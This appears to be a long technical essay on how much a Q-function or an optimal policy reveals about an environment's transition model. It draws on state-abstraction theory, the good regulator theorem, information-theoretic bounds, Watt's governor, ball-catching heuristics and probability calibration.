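We can also compare a Q-function with a model by asking which states each lets us treat as the same. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a function that maps each state to an abstract state. Usually several states map to the same abstract state, and the agent sees only the abstract state. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders the possible rules for merging states from strict to loose. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises what each rule preserves.

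| Merged states must agree on | Planning after merging | Q-learning after merging |
|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions | optimal | optimal |
| Q-values under every policy | optimal | optimal |
| Q∗ for every action | optimal | optimal |
| best action and its value | optimal | may not converge, but its policy is optimal |
| best action only | may be suboptimal | may be suboptimal |

Q∗ is in the middle of the hierarchy, and a policy alone is at the bottom. The rule above Q∗, which preserves the Q-values of every policy, resembles proper value equivalence.

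In the three-state process, action a is optimal in every state, so the loosest rule for merging states combines all three into one. The policy "always take a" still works. But in the merged process both actions earn the same reward and lead back to the same state, so a planner using it has no basis for choosing a over b.

Walsh and colleagues give an example that separates the three loosest rules. An agent moves around a grid with coordinates X and Y. It can also raise a counter for a fixed penalty, or change a colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour. Preserving Q∗ requires X, Y and the colour, because Q∗ includes the value of every action, even changing the colour, which an optimal agent never does. Preserving the best action and its value requires only X and Y. Preserving just the best action requires only X, but planning with X alone gives a suboptimal policy.

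The ranking shows which differences between states a Q-function keeps, but not how much the Q-function reveals about transitions. In the three-state process, Q∗ distinguishes all three states but does not determine where action a leads from s2. Some applications need no model at all. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) compresses the states of language-model agents without requiring the compressed process to preserve the environment's dynamics.

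### Moving the reward

A transition function stays true when the goal changes, so a good test of whether an agent has one is to change the goal and see what the agent does before it learns from new experience.

When the reward moves from s3 to s2, as in the earlier case, the best policy is to take b throughout, which is worth 2/3 from s1. But the stored Q-values are still 8/15 for a and 5/15 for b, so an agent that relies on them takes a. If it reaches s2, it leaves immediately, because a has the higher stored value there too. Its behaviour is worth 2/15, a fifth of the best achievable value. Q-learning would eventually correct the Q-values, but only after the agent had tried the actions again.

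Knowing the old reward as well doesn't solve the problem, because a false model can fit both Q∗ and the old reward exactly. Suppose that in the model, action a leads from s1 to s2 with probability 0.1, to s3 with probability 42/55 (about 0.76) and back to s1 otherwise, while b leads from s1 to s3 with probability 2/11 and back to s1 otherwise. All other transitions are correct. Someone planning for the new reward with this model would take a in s1, because in the model only a leads to s2, although in reality b is three times as likely as a to lead there.

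The *successor representation*, which Dayan introduced in 1993, handles this change without a stored transition function. For each state and action, it records the discounted number of future visits the agent can expect to make to every state if it takes that action and then follows its current policy. To find a Q-value, the agent multiplies each expected number of visits by the reward in that state and adds up the results. Under the old policy of always taking a, the entries for s1 are as follows.

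| Action in s1 | Discounted visits to s2 | Discounted visits to s3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2/15 | 8/15 |
| b | 5/15 | 5/15 |

With the reward in s3, the right-hand column gives the original Q-values. With the reward in s2, the agent reads the other column and switches to b at once. By the same calculation, it stays in s2. But if a and b swapped their effects in s1, the stored visits would be wrong and the agent would have to relearn them. The visits also depend on the old policy, so in a larger environment the agent's first choice after the reward moves may not be the best one.

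An observer who has this table, however, can recover the complete transition function from it. The table amounts to a set of Q-functions for one policy, with a separate goal for each state, and the resulting linear equations have exactly one solution. An agent that only multiplies visits by rewards never solves those equations, so by the standards of the previous section it does not use the transition function as a simulator.

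### The same test on animals and people

Psychologists ran tests like this on animals long before anyone applied them to artificial agents. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Then they give the rat access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivers food. A rat that connects the lever with this particular food should press less. Rats do press less after moderate training, but after long training they often keep pressing as before.

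Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed a computational explanation for this pattern in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. In their theory, the brain has one system that searches through possible outcomes and another that stores values, and it relies on whichever is less uncertain at the time. Early in training, the stored values are based on too little experience to be reliable, so search controls behaviour. After long training, the stored values take over.

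*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek et al., 2017) used a design that can also detect a successor representation. People first learned which states led to which rewards. Then the rewards changed for some people and the transitions changed for others, and they all chose again without revisiting the starting states. An agent with only stored Q-values should fail to adjust to either change, and one with a full model should adjust equally well to both. An agent with only a successor representation should adjust to changed rewards but not to changed transitions. People adjusted to both, but better to changed rewards. That fits a mixture of a successor representation and something more like a model, and is hard to explain with either alone.

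A test of this kind can give the wrong result when an agent's states carry more information than the experimenter assumes. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) shows this for a popular two-stage task. A first choice usually leads to one second-stage state and occasionally to another, and the chance of reward in each changes over time. Suppose a choice leads to its unusual state and is rewarded there. An agent that knows the transitions will next pick the other option, because that option usually leads to the rewarded state. Simple model-free learning favours repeating the first choice. But Akam and colleagues also simulated model-free agents that treated recent outcomes as part of the current state. Such an agent can learn from repeated experience that one option is likely to be rewarded after a reward in one second-stage state, and the other option after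 a reward in the other state, so it behaves much like a planner.

The same trick works in the three-state process. If the reward has often moved between s2 and s3, an agent can store separate Q-values for "in s1, reward last seen in s2" and "in s1, reward last seen in s3". It needs a larger table, but it will switch as soon as it sees the reward in its new place. Passing such a test is therefore good evidence of a model only if the change is new to the agent. Failing is more informative, at least when the agent has noticed the change, because it means the agent did not use a correct model to make that choice, even if it contains one.

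### Q-functions that turn into models

A Q-function can also be designed to contain a model. Pong, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Models*, trained Q-functions that take a goal state g as an extra input and whose reward is minus the distance between the next state and g. If the discount factor is zero, only the next state counts, so in a deterministic environment

Q(s,a,g) = −(distance from the next state to g).

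This is zero only when the next state is g, so one can find where an action leads by looking for the goal at which its Q-value is zero. In an environment with chance, a reward of 1 for landing exactly on g and 0 otherwise would work better. The Q-value would then be P(g|s,a), which would be 0.8 for action a in s1 with s3 as the goal.

A one-step model like this doesn't help with distant goals by itself, so Pong and colleagues add the horizon τ as another input. The Q-value now measures how close the agent will get to g by the end of the horizon if it tries to reach g. At τ = 0 this is the one-step model. At longer horizons it becomes more like an ordinary Q-function, which summarises the result of a whole course of action without recording the steps in between. Each stored transition can be used to train on every goal and every horizon, so the method learns far more from it than it would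 from a single reward. On a range of simulated control tasks, the method needed much less experience than purely model-free methods and ended up performing better than purely model-based ones.

The training method was model-free, but part of what it produced is a predictive model by any reasonable standard. The choice of goals and horizon explains this, since a reward for a single distant goal would have produced ordinary Q-values.

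### Is a Q-function a minimal model?

There is some reason to call an ordinary Q-function a minimal model, meaning the least that an agent must know about its world to act well. A Q-function is decision-sufficient for its task, and unlike a policy, it records how much worse each alternative would be. Combined with the reward, it also restricts what the environment's transition function could be. Suppose a randomly filled table for the three-state process has 3 for action a in s1 and lower numbers everywhere else. Since s1 gives no reward and γ is 0.5, the next state would need an average value of 6, but no state in the table has a value above 3, so no transition function could make the table correct.

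Without the reward, however, a Q-function implies nothing about the world. We can build the degenerate model from *any* table of numbers, even a random one. If every action leads to state z and the rewards are Q(s,a) − γ max Q(z,a′), maximizing over a′, then Q is the optimal Q-function of that model. Being able to turn a Q-function into a model is therefore no evidence that the Q-function matches the world.

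Q∗ is also not "minimal." A policy contains less than Q∗ and is enough for acting well on a single task. The best action and its value are enough for planning, and they too are less than Q∗ contains. Letcher and colleagues also cite a proof that, in some families of environments, the transition function has an exponentially smaller representation than Q∗.

I think of a Q-function as a set of constraints on the transition function. Only someone who knows the reward function can work out what those constraints are. One Q-function usually provides too few of them to replan when the goal changes. Q-functions for enough different goals determine the transition function fully, so it then makes little difference to an observer whether the agent stored values or transitions.

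## What competence at one task reveals about the environment

Removing the numbers from a Q-function leaves a lookup table for one task, such as "s1: a; s2: a; s3: a". If competence at even one task required a model, this table would count as a model. The best-known theorem on the subject implies that it does.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby were cyberneticians, who studied control in machines and living things. Engineers of the time regarded a model as one possible aid to controlling a system. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby wanted to show that a model was necessary. They thought the result would also give neuroscience a theoretical basis, because a brain that regulates its owner's survival would have to model its surroundings.

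In their setting, a system produces an event s with fixed probability p(s), a regulator responds with an event r, and the two together determine an outcome z. A regulator is therefore a set of probabilities p(r|s). It is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes spread out.

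To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to an event s with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. Moving a little probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one makes the distribution more uneven and lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Every response that an optimal regulator gives to s must therefore lead to the same outcome. Varying the response has no benefit, so the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to s. Its response is then a function of the event, r = h(s), and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

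By that definition every deterministic policy is a model, including one that does the same thing everywhere. Suppose days are either cold or mild, and a controller can heat a house, leave it alone or flood it. Heating only on cold days keeps the house at 20 degrees, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. Flooding the house every day also gives an entropy of zero. Both policies are good regulators in Conant and Ashby's sense, and always flooding the house counts as a model of the weather.

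Conant and Ashby claim more in their abstract than they prove. They describe the regulator as isomorphic with the system, which suggests a one-to-one match, but their proof yields a mapping that may send every event to the same response. They acknowledge that almost any such assertion could be made true by adjusting the definitions, but they believed their case was worth stating. They also concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and dismiss these as unnecessarily complex.

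John Wentworth (johnswentworth), who proposed the search for selection theorems, considers the paper's title and summary badly misleading. His main complaint is that the paper's discussion suggests a regulator that must work out the system's event s from other inputs, but the proof uses p(r|s), as if the regulator saw s directly. A regulator that just copies s then qualifies as a model. Wentworth points out that the proof also works for a regulator that sees only an input x that determines s. Its response then depends on x only through s, so it *behaves* like a regulator that first works out s, though it need not do so internally. His repaired theorem requires more, adding limited memory and a task that varies.

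Readers who discussed the critique on LessWrong argued mostly about entropy. One imagined a regulator that cannot reliably keep the streets clean but can reliably let them fill with rubbish. Minimising entropy favours the rubbish. Another replied that "good" here means good at keeping things regular, and that Conant and Ashby define it that way openly. Wentworth suggested that the choice costs little, because one can rewrite a reward as an entropy by attaching random coin flips to each outcome, with more flips for worse outcomes. But the total entropy is then

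H(Z) + the expected number of flips,

so the regulator still gains by making the outcome itself predictable. As a further commenter worked out, cancelling the first term requires a number of flips that depends on how likely each outcome is, which is the very thing the regulator controls. Maximising reward and minimising entropy are closely related problems, but a proof about one does not carry over to the other without more work.

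The post *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that none of this conflicts with the success of model-free learning. To maximise expected utility, an agent needs to know only how utility depends on its policy, and a good value function is enough for that. Wentworth agreed about the original theorem and, with more reservation, about his own version.

The same post discusses the internal model principle from control theory. Under this principle, a linear controller that has to follow a signal without lasting error must contain a model of that signal. For example, a cruise control that holds a car at constant speed up a long hill needs a component that adds up past errors, because only such a component keeps the throttle open once the error is gone. This component models the constant signal the controller has to produce, but it has no information about the car's engine.

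### How many bits a policy carries

Whether an optimal policy *is* a model depends on how "model" is defined. A different question is how much someone could learn about the environment by looking at the policy. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) gives an exact answer for a large class of tasks.

A hypothetical observer knows the reward function but nothing about the transitions, and so treats every possible transition function as equally likely. The mutual information between environment and policy is the average amount by which learning the optimal policy reduces this observer's uncertainty, measured in bits, where one bit halves the possibilities. With n states and m actions, it is exactly n log₂ m. This holds for every non-constant reward that depends only on the state, whether the agent maximises discounted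 reward, average reward or the total over a fixed period.

A deterministic policy without memory picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ such policies. The proof starts with any two of them, π and ρ, and an environment in which π is optimal. In every state where the two policies choose differently, it swaps the effects of their chosen actions. ρ now has the same consequences that π had before, so ρ is optimal in the new environment. The swap only rearranges the numbers that describe an environment, so it preserves volume in the space of environments, and repeating it restores the original environment. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of that space.

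These shares might still overlap, because two policies could both be optimal in the same environment. Harwood and colleagues show that the environments where such ties occur have zero volume. The difference in value between two policies, π and ρ, is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities. Such a function is smooth, and it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, as a line drawn on a page has no area. One environment where π and ρ differ in value is enough to rule out the first case. In one such environment, π's action in a state where the policies differ leads with certainty to the state with the highest reward, and every other action, in that state or any other, leads to a random state, so π earns more than ρ.

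So the mⁿ policies divide the space of environments into mⁿ equal parts, and learning which part contains the true environment gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits. With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, so learning the part gives 3 bits.

The number n log₂ m is also the length of the table when written as compactly as possible. The table singles out one of mⁿ possibilities, so it cannot convey more than this, whatever the observer believes beforehand. Harwood and colleagues prove that the observer learns this maximum under any prior that treats the actions in each state as interchangeable. Under other priors, the observer learns less. For example, if the observer is already 90% sure, independently for each of three states, that a is the better action, the table conveys about 1.4 bits.

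The three-state process contains a tie of the kind the theorem excludes, because both actions in s3 lead to s1. Such ties are negligible under a uniform prior, but that prior also gives probability zero to every environment in which some transition is impossible, including all board games and mazes. Mazes often have two equally short routes, and an observer who sees one optimal policy there may learn less than the formula suggests.

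An observer also needs to know the reward to gain these bits. If the observer sees the agent take action a in s1 but thinks the reward is equally likely to be in s2 or s3, the observer does not learn which action is better for reaching s3.

An optimal policy carries much less information than a transition function. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries at most 20 log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The transition function has 19 free probabilities for each of the 100 pairs of state and action, or 1,900 real numbers in total. Writing each of them to a modest precision of 8 bits would take 15,200 bits, more than 300 times as much. The gap widens as environments grow, because the policy's information is proportional to the number of states, while the size of the transition function is roughly proportional to the square of that number.

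The policy rules out all but one part in 95 trillion of the space of environments. But the space has 1,900 dimensions, so shrinking the range of each number by less than 2% would reduce the volume by the same factor.

### A policy that fits almost any probabilities

Knowing an optimal policy need not narrow the range of possible values for any single transition probability. The following construction shows this for every policy and every non-constant reward that depends only on the state.

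Begin with an environment in which nothing the agent does makes a difference. Choose any probabilities q(s′) for the next state, all above zero, and let every action in every state lead to s′ with probability q(s′). All policies are then equally good. Now choose the policy π that is to become optimal. Let x be a state with the highest reward and y a state with the lowest. In each state s, tilt the action that π recommends slightly towards x:

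P(x|s,π(s)) = q(x) + ε and P(y|s,π(s)) = q(y) − ε,

where ε is positive and smaller than q(y). Leave everything else alone.

In this environment, the next state depends only on whether the agent follows π at the present step, so each decision affects only the next reward. Following π raises the expected value of that reward by ε[r(x) − r(y)]. π is therefore the only optimal policy, whether the agent maximizes the next reward, the sum of the next thousand or an infinite discounted sum. The numbers q(s′) were arbitrary, so any given transition probability could have any value strictly between 0 and 1.

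Two versions of the three-state process illustrate this. The reward is again 1 in s3 and 0 elsewhere, and the transition probabilities are the same from every state.

| Environment and action | Next state s1 | Next state s2 | Next state s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, a | 0.975 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Poor, b | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Rich, a | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.985 |
| Rich, b | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.980 |

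"Always take a" is the only optimal policy in both environments. Someone who sees only the policy cannot tell whether action a leads to s3 once in 67 attempts or almost every time, or even whether the agent will do well or badly. A longer horizon does not help, because the policy is the same at every horizon.

With discounted reward, the starting probabilities can even differ from state to state if x and y are the states with the highest and lowest value in the untilted environment. The tilt then raises the value of every state by the same amount, so x remains better than y and π is again the only optimal policy. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, an observer could pick one unchosen action in each state and set the 380 free probabilities of those actions at will without contradicting the 46 bits.

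None of this conflicts with the theorem of Harwood and colleagues, because the bits concern comparisons. Suppose that two numbers are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and someone reveals that the first is larger. That is one bit of information, and it raises the best guess for the first number from 1/2 to 2/3, but the number could still lie anywhere in the range. An optimal policy gives ordinal information of the same kind. For each state s and each action a that the policy rejects, it implies

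Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) v∗(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) v∗(s′),

and nothing further. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 80 such inequalities on 1,900 numbers, and v∗ itself depends on the unknown probabilities.

In the rich environment, the choice between a and b hardly matters. Always taking b yields 99.5% of the best achievable average reward, so a real learner might never notice the difference. An observer who knew that the choice mattered could conclude more about the environment. If a's probability of reaching s3 were known to exceed b's by at least 0.5, then a's probability would have to be at least 0.5. But a policy, unlike a Q-function, doesn't record the size of the advantage, so the observer would have to get it from somewhere else.

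The theorem is also fragile when the stakes are small, because it assumes exact optimality. In the rich environment, an agent allowed to fall short by 1% could follow any policy. Harwood and colleagues leave open how the information shrinks as the permitted shortfall grows. They also leave open what happens when the agent chooses at random, remembers the past or sees only part of the state, and when the reward depends on the action.

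### The governor and the fielder

Physical devices show the same pattern. The classic example is Watt's governor, which kept steam engines at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage closes the throttle valve. As the engine slows down, the balls fall and the valve opens.

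In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used James Watt's governor to argue that a system can control something well without representing it. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction, but in Watt's device these are not separate steps. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he defended the more general view that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, as an open empirical hypothesis.

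William Bechtel objected that the governor does contain a representation, because the angle of the arms stands for the speed of the engine. Physics supports at least the correlation. For arms of negligible weight, the formula in CodeCogs' *Centifugal and Inertia Engine Governors* reduces to

cos θ = g / (Lω²),

where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, L is their length, g is the strength of gravity and ω is the speed of rotation. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute and about 60 degrees at 60 turns. When the speed is steady, anyone can read it off the angle, and the valve responds to that angle.

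But Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* also describes how a system with representations can operate on them without needing the world. The governor cannot do this. If the engine stops, the arms drop, and no part of the device can work out what would happen if the valve opened. By the standards set out earlier, the governor tracks the engine's present state and uses what it tracks, but it has no transition function.

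The governor's construction reveals something about engines to anyone who knows that it works. The linkage closes the valve at high speed, so more steam must make the engine go faster. Written as a table, the rule is to close the valve when the engine is too fast and open it when the engine is too slow, which is at most two bits of information. The weights and friction carry a little more, since a governor that steadies one engine can make another repeatedly surge and slow down, but an engineer could not reconstruct the engine from all of this together.

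Catching a ball seems more likely to need prediction. According to one theory, a baseball outfielder works out where the ball will land and runs there; according to another, the fielder follows a gaze heuristic, a simple rule about the angle at which the ball appears. McLeod and Dienes explain Chapman's 1968 analysis. Let α be the angle of the fielder's gaze above the horizontal. For a ball in parabolic flight, tan α rises at a constant rate if and only if the fielder is standing where the ball will land. Chapman suggested that a fielder who starts elsewhere could run so as to keep the rate constant.

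A little algebra shows why this works. If the ball lands at time T, its height at time t is ½gt(T − t). A fielder who runs at a steady speed and arrives just in time closes the horizontal distance to the ball steadily, so that distance is k(T − t) for some constant k. Dividing height by distance gives

tan α = (g/2k) t,

which rises at a constant rate. Conversely, suppose that the fielder somehow keeps tan α rising steadily. When the ball reaches the ground its height is zero, but tan α is not, and this is possible only if the distance is zero too. The fielder is there.

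The converse does not depend on gravity or the parabola. In *No free lunch in ball catching*, Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018) prove that the rule intercepts any parabolic ball, whatever the value of g, and they extend the proof to flights distorted by air resistance. Watching a fielder who follows the rule therefore reveals almost nothing about how balls move, except that the running speeds the rule requires are within human reach.

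However, a human fielder's path alone doesn't show whether they are following the rule, because a planner can produce the same behaviour. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a catcher with a model of the ball's flight, noisy vision and a limited running speed. At every step, the catcher planned where to move and look to best balance success against effort. In one set-up, taken from an experiment with people, the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from the landing point. The simulated catcher's path satisfied all four heuristics that researchers had proposed for human catchers, about as precisely as people's paths do.

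The catcher's path no longer matched any of the heuristics when Belousov and colleagues sent the ball over its head, too far to reach by running backwards. The catcher had to turn away from the ball, sprint and look round again later, relying on its predictions while it was not looking. The amount of prediction also depended on noise and reaction time. With long delays and reliable predictions the catcher ran straight to the expected landing point, and with unreliable predictions it turned to look at the ball several times. So prediction is necessary for some catches but not others, although the physics of the ball is the same.

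Höfer and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation. Controllers that predicted the landing point performed better under random noise, while the gaze rule performed better when there was air resistance that the predictors' model left out. They also ran a model-free search for a rule that turned the pixels of a simple simulated camera into running commands. The best policy it found ended up about 3 centimetres from the ball on average, and its commands agreed with those of a hand-built gaze rule 89% of the time. The search considered only linear rules, which excluded the predictive controllers. The experiment therefore shows that model-free learning can discover the gaze rule, but not whether it would still arrive at that rule if predictive controllers were included in the search.

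Höfer and colleagues prove that the angles used by the gaze rule are not Markov, meaning that their present values are not enough to determine how they will change. The same angle, rising at the same rate, could come from a slow ball nearby or a fast one far away. An agent that keeps only these quantities can catch balls but lacks the information to predict their flight.

Changing the reward can also change how much of the world the policy reflects. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the exact optimal policies for pursuing a target that moves at constant velocity. They range from going straight to where the target will be to moving towards where it is now. When the reward penalizes only effort, the optimal policy is mainly predictive. An agent that always heads for the target's current position would have the same policy if the target moved in the opposite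 direction.

### One task that contains many

Regulating a steam engine and catching a ball are narrow tasks. Someone who runs a business also has a single objective, profit, but has to set prices, hire people, borrow money and deal with customers who want different things. An optimal policy for all this would presumably reveal more about the world than the governor does about steam engines.

The tilting construction depends on being free to change *everything* about the environment, not on the size of the task. It still works with a million states and ten actions, where an optimal policy contains about 3.3 million bits but the transition function has about ten trillion free probabilities. Someone watching a business, however, already knows a lot about its environment, such as what a contract pays and that the wording of an order does not alter how a machine works. This knowledge can let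 them measure other things about the environment from the owner's choices.

Suppose an insurer maximises expected profit and a certain kind of claim costs it 100. It accepts customers who pay a premium of 21 and turns away those who offer 19. If these choices are optimal, the probability of a claim is between 0.19 and 0.21. The insurer's decision policy is still a list of situations with an action for each, and it still serves a single reward. But because the premiums are known, its choices across many different premiums show roughly what the probability is. If the probability changed from 0.2 to 0.5, the insurer's choices would be wrong.

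More generally, any set of goals can become one task if the current goal is part of the state. In the three-state process, suppose the agent draws a card in s1 that reads "s2" or "s3", and gets a reward of 1 if the next state matches the card. The optimal policy is to take a after drawing "s3" and b after drawing "s2". This policy is goal-conditioned, even though there is only one reward function. The number of reward functions is therefore a poor measure of how general an agent is. The number of different problems the agent faces in the environment matters more, as does whether the observer knows enough about the stakes to interpret the agent's choices.

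The objection is largely right, since competence at one sufficiently varied task can reveal as much as competence at many goals. But it reveals only what the task tests. If no customer ever asks for flood insurance, the insurer's policy contains no information about floods. A high total score can also hide failures. An insurer that turns away every customer in a line of business worth 0.5% of its profits can still earn 99.5% of the maximum profit, even though those refusals are mistakes and would mislead anyone who inferred probabilities from them. Richens and colleagues assume a bound on the failure rate for each goal separately, so an agent cannot make up for failing at one goal by succeeding at others.

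## What an agent that looks one step ahead must know

We could infer a probability from the insurer's decisions because the insurer faced the same risk at many known premiums. Richens and colleagues vary the goals instead. In the simplest family of goals, each goal concerns only the state that follows the agent's next action. Even if an agent performs perfectly on all of these goals, we can't tell from its choices whether a given transition is rare or almost certain.

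### Theorem 2

For goals of depth 1, the main theorem of Richens and colleagues gives only a trivial bound. This could mean that agents with such goals need no model, or just that the proof can't be used to recover the model they have. A second theorem settles the question for goals of the form "be in Y next", where Y is any set of states. For example, an agent in s1 of the three-state process might be told to be in s3 next, or to be in either s1 or s2. A choice between two such goals, "be in Y next or be in Z next", is also a goal of this form, because it means being in the union of Y and Z next.

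For every state s and every set Y, an optimal myopic agent takes an action with the highest value of

P(Y|s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a),

with the sum running over the states s′ in Y. Theorem 2 concerns an observer who has this agent's whole policy and wants an estimate P̂ of guaranteed accuracy, |P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)| ≤ ε. It states that the policy supports no better guarantee than ε = 1, which excludes nothing, since no two probabilities differ by more than 1. (Anyone can guess ½ and be wrong by at most ½ without looking at the policy. The real content of the theorem is that the policy leaves the whole range from 0 to 1 open.)

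The proof starts from what an optimal myopic agent needs, which is a table of the best action for each current state and each set of goal states. With 20 states there are more than a million such sets, so the table has about 21 million entries. Knowing which action is most likely to reach each single state is not enough to fill it in. Suppose that action a reaches s1 with probability 0.5 and never reaches s2, b reaches s2 with probability 0.5 and never reaches s1, and c reaches each with probability 0.4. Then c is the best action for "s1 or s2", with a total probability of 0.8, though it is not the best for either state alone.

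If all actions in an environment have the same effects, P(s′|s,a) is the same for every a, and every possible table is optimal. This holds whatever the shared value is, so any table the observer finds is consistent with any value of that transition probability.

### The same choices with other probabilities

This proof depends on environments where the agent's actions make no difference, which looks like a loophole. Such environments are a vanishingly small share of all environments, and Nayebi excludes them by assuming that somewhere the choice of action changes what happens next. It also seems empty to call an agent competent where it cannot fail. Perhaps the policy does limit the probabilities once the observer knows that actions matter.

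It does not, and another construction shows why. Pick any probabilities q(s′) and any weight w below 1, and replace the transition function with

P_new(s′|s,a) = (1 − w) P(s′|s,a) + w q(s′).

It is as if, with probability w, the environment ignored the action and drew the next state from q. The agent can't influence those cases, so they give it no reason to choose differently. In symbols, for any two actions and any set Y,

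P_new(Y|s,a) − P_new(Y|s,b) = (1 − w) [P(Y|s,a) − P(Y|s,b)].

Every difference between actions shrinks by the same factor and keeps its sign, so the ranking of actions for each goal stays the same, including any ties.

For s1 in the three-state process, let w be 0.9, and let q give probability 0.9 to s1 and 0.05 to each of the other two states.

| Environment and action in s1 | Next state s1 | Next state s2 | Next state s3 |
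|---|---|---|---|
| Original, a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Original, b | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mixed, a | 0.81 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Mixed, b | 0.81 | 0.105 | 0.085 |

The chance that a leads to s3 falls from 0.8 to 0.125, and every other probability changes too. But a is still the better action for reaching s3, b is still better for reaching s2, and neither is better for staying in s1. An agent told to reach s3 follows the same policy in both environments, but it usually succeeds in the original and usually fails in the mixed one.

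With w close to 1 and a suitable q, any transition probability can take any value strictly between 0 and 1. If actions mattered in the original environment, they still matter in the mixed one, so Theorem 2 holds without the loophole.

The argument also covers agents that make mistakes. An agent whose failure rate is at most δ for every one-step goal still meets that bound after mixing, because even the best agent can't affect the outcome in the added cases. Mixing also reduces the share of the best achievable chance that a mistake loses. Taking b when told to reach s3 loses half of that chance in the original environment, but only about a third in the mixed one.

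### Which action is better, but not by how much

What survives mixing is ordinal information. For each state and goal, the policy shows which action is best:

P(Y|s,π(s,Y)) ≥ P(Y|s,a) for every other action a.

The policy does rule out some environments. For example, an agent that takes a to reach s3 can't be in an environment where the effects of a and b in s1 are swapped. Richens and colleagues write that no procedure can "even partially determine" the transition probabilities from a myopic agent's policy. That is correct for each probability taken separately, which is the sense their proof uses, but it is too strong for all of them together, because the policy excludes many combinations of values.

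Harwood and colleagues' theorem that an optimal policy for one reward carries n log₂ m bits also holds for a reward collected after a single step, as long as every state can be the starting state. (If the agent always starts in s1, its choices in other states don't affect a one-step reward.) An optimal policy for "be in s3 next" therefore carries 3 bits, the same as the policies for longer horizons.

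An agent that is optimal for *every* one-step goal reveals more. Compared with b, action a can't make all three next states more likely or all three less likely, because the probabilities add up to 1. That leaves six patterns of more and less likely next states for each starting state, all equally probable to an observer who knows nothing else. The policy therefore reveals log₂ 6 bits per starting state, or about 7.8 bits in total.

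The comparisons become finer with more states. If action a makes s1 more likely and s2 less likely, the agent's choice for the goal "s1 or s2" shows which change is larger. Goals with more states compare sums of several changes. An observer can use many such comparisons to narrow down the ratios between the changes, but not their absolute sizes, because mixing shrinks all the changes by the same factor.

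### What a known probability adds

Mixing works because the observer has no action with known probabilities to compare the others with. Suppose that s1 offers a third action, c, and the observer knows that c leads to each of the three states with probability ⅓. When told to reach s3, the agent still takes a, so a must reach s3 at least a third of the time. When told to be in s1 or s2, it takes c, which succeeds with probability ⅔. Action b must therefore land in s1 or s2 at most two-thirds of the time, so it also reaches s3 at least a third of the time. The only distribution one can still mix in without changing c is c's own, which moves the other probabilities towards ⅓ but never past it.

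The observer can learn more by comparing a with an option that can be adjusted, like the insurer's premiums. Suppose the observer offers the agent a series of one-step choices between taking a, which wins if it leads to s3, and a lottery ticket that wins with a stated probability t. A competent agent takes a when t is below 0.8, the probability that a leads to s3, and the ticket when t is above it. The observer can start at 0.5 and halve the remaining interval each time. The agent takes a at 0.5 and 0.75, the ticket at 0.875 and 0.8125, and a at 0.78125. These five choices place the probability between 0.78125 and 0.8125, and ten choices place it in an interval narrower than 0.001.

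The idea is old in decision theory. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived numerical probabilities from a person's choices among bets. As Richens and colleagues point out, his theorem recovers the person's beliefs but doesn't show that they are true. We can infer the true probability from the ticket only because we assumed that the agent bets well.

Machine learning uses the same principle. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) describes a method by Langford and Zadrozny that trains a family of yes-or-no classifiers and combines their answers into an estimated probability. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, apply the principle to language models whose probabilities users cannot see. Some providers let a user add a bonus to the model's score for one answer. On a yes-or-no question, a suitable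 bonus for "yes" makes the model answer "yes" exactly when its probability for "yes" is above a chosen threshold. Repeating the question with different bonuses would reveal the model's probability by binary search, though that probability may be inaccurate.

The usual training of language models already contains such bets. Take a prediction with two possible outcomes, where the model reports probability p for an event. Imagine that someone offers it a bet at price t, which pays 1 if the event happens. A model with p below t declines, and misses a gain of 1 − t if the event happens. A model with p above t accepts, and loses t if the event doesn't happen. Plaud and colleagues use the fact that common scoring rules are weighted sums of these losses over all prices. With weight 1/[t(1 − t)], an event that happens costs the model

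∫ (1 − t) / [t(1 − t)] dt = ∫ 1/t dt = −log p,

with t running from p to 1, since those are the bets it wrongly declined. This is the logarithmic loss that language models minimise. It is lowest on average when the reported probability is the true one, so ordering the possibilities correctly is not enough.

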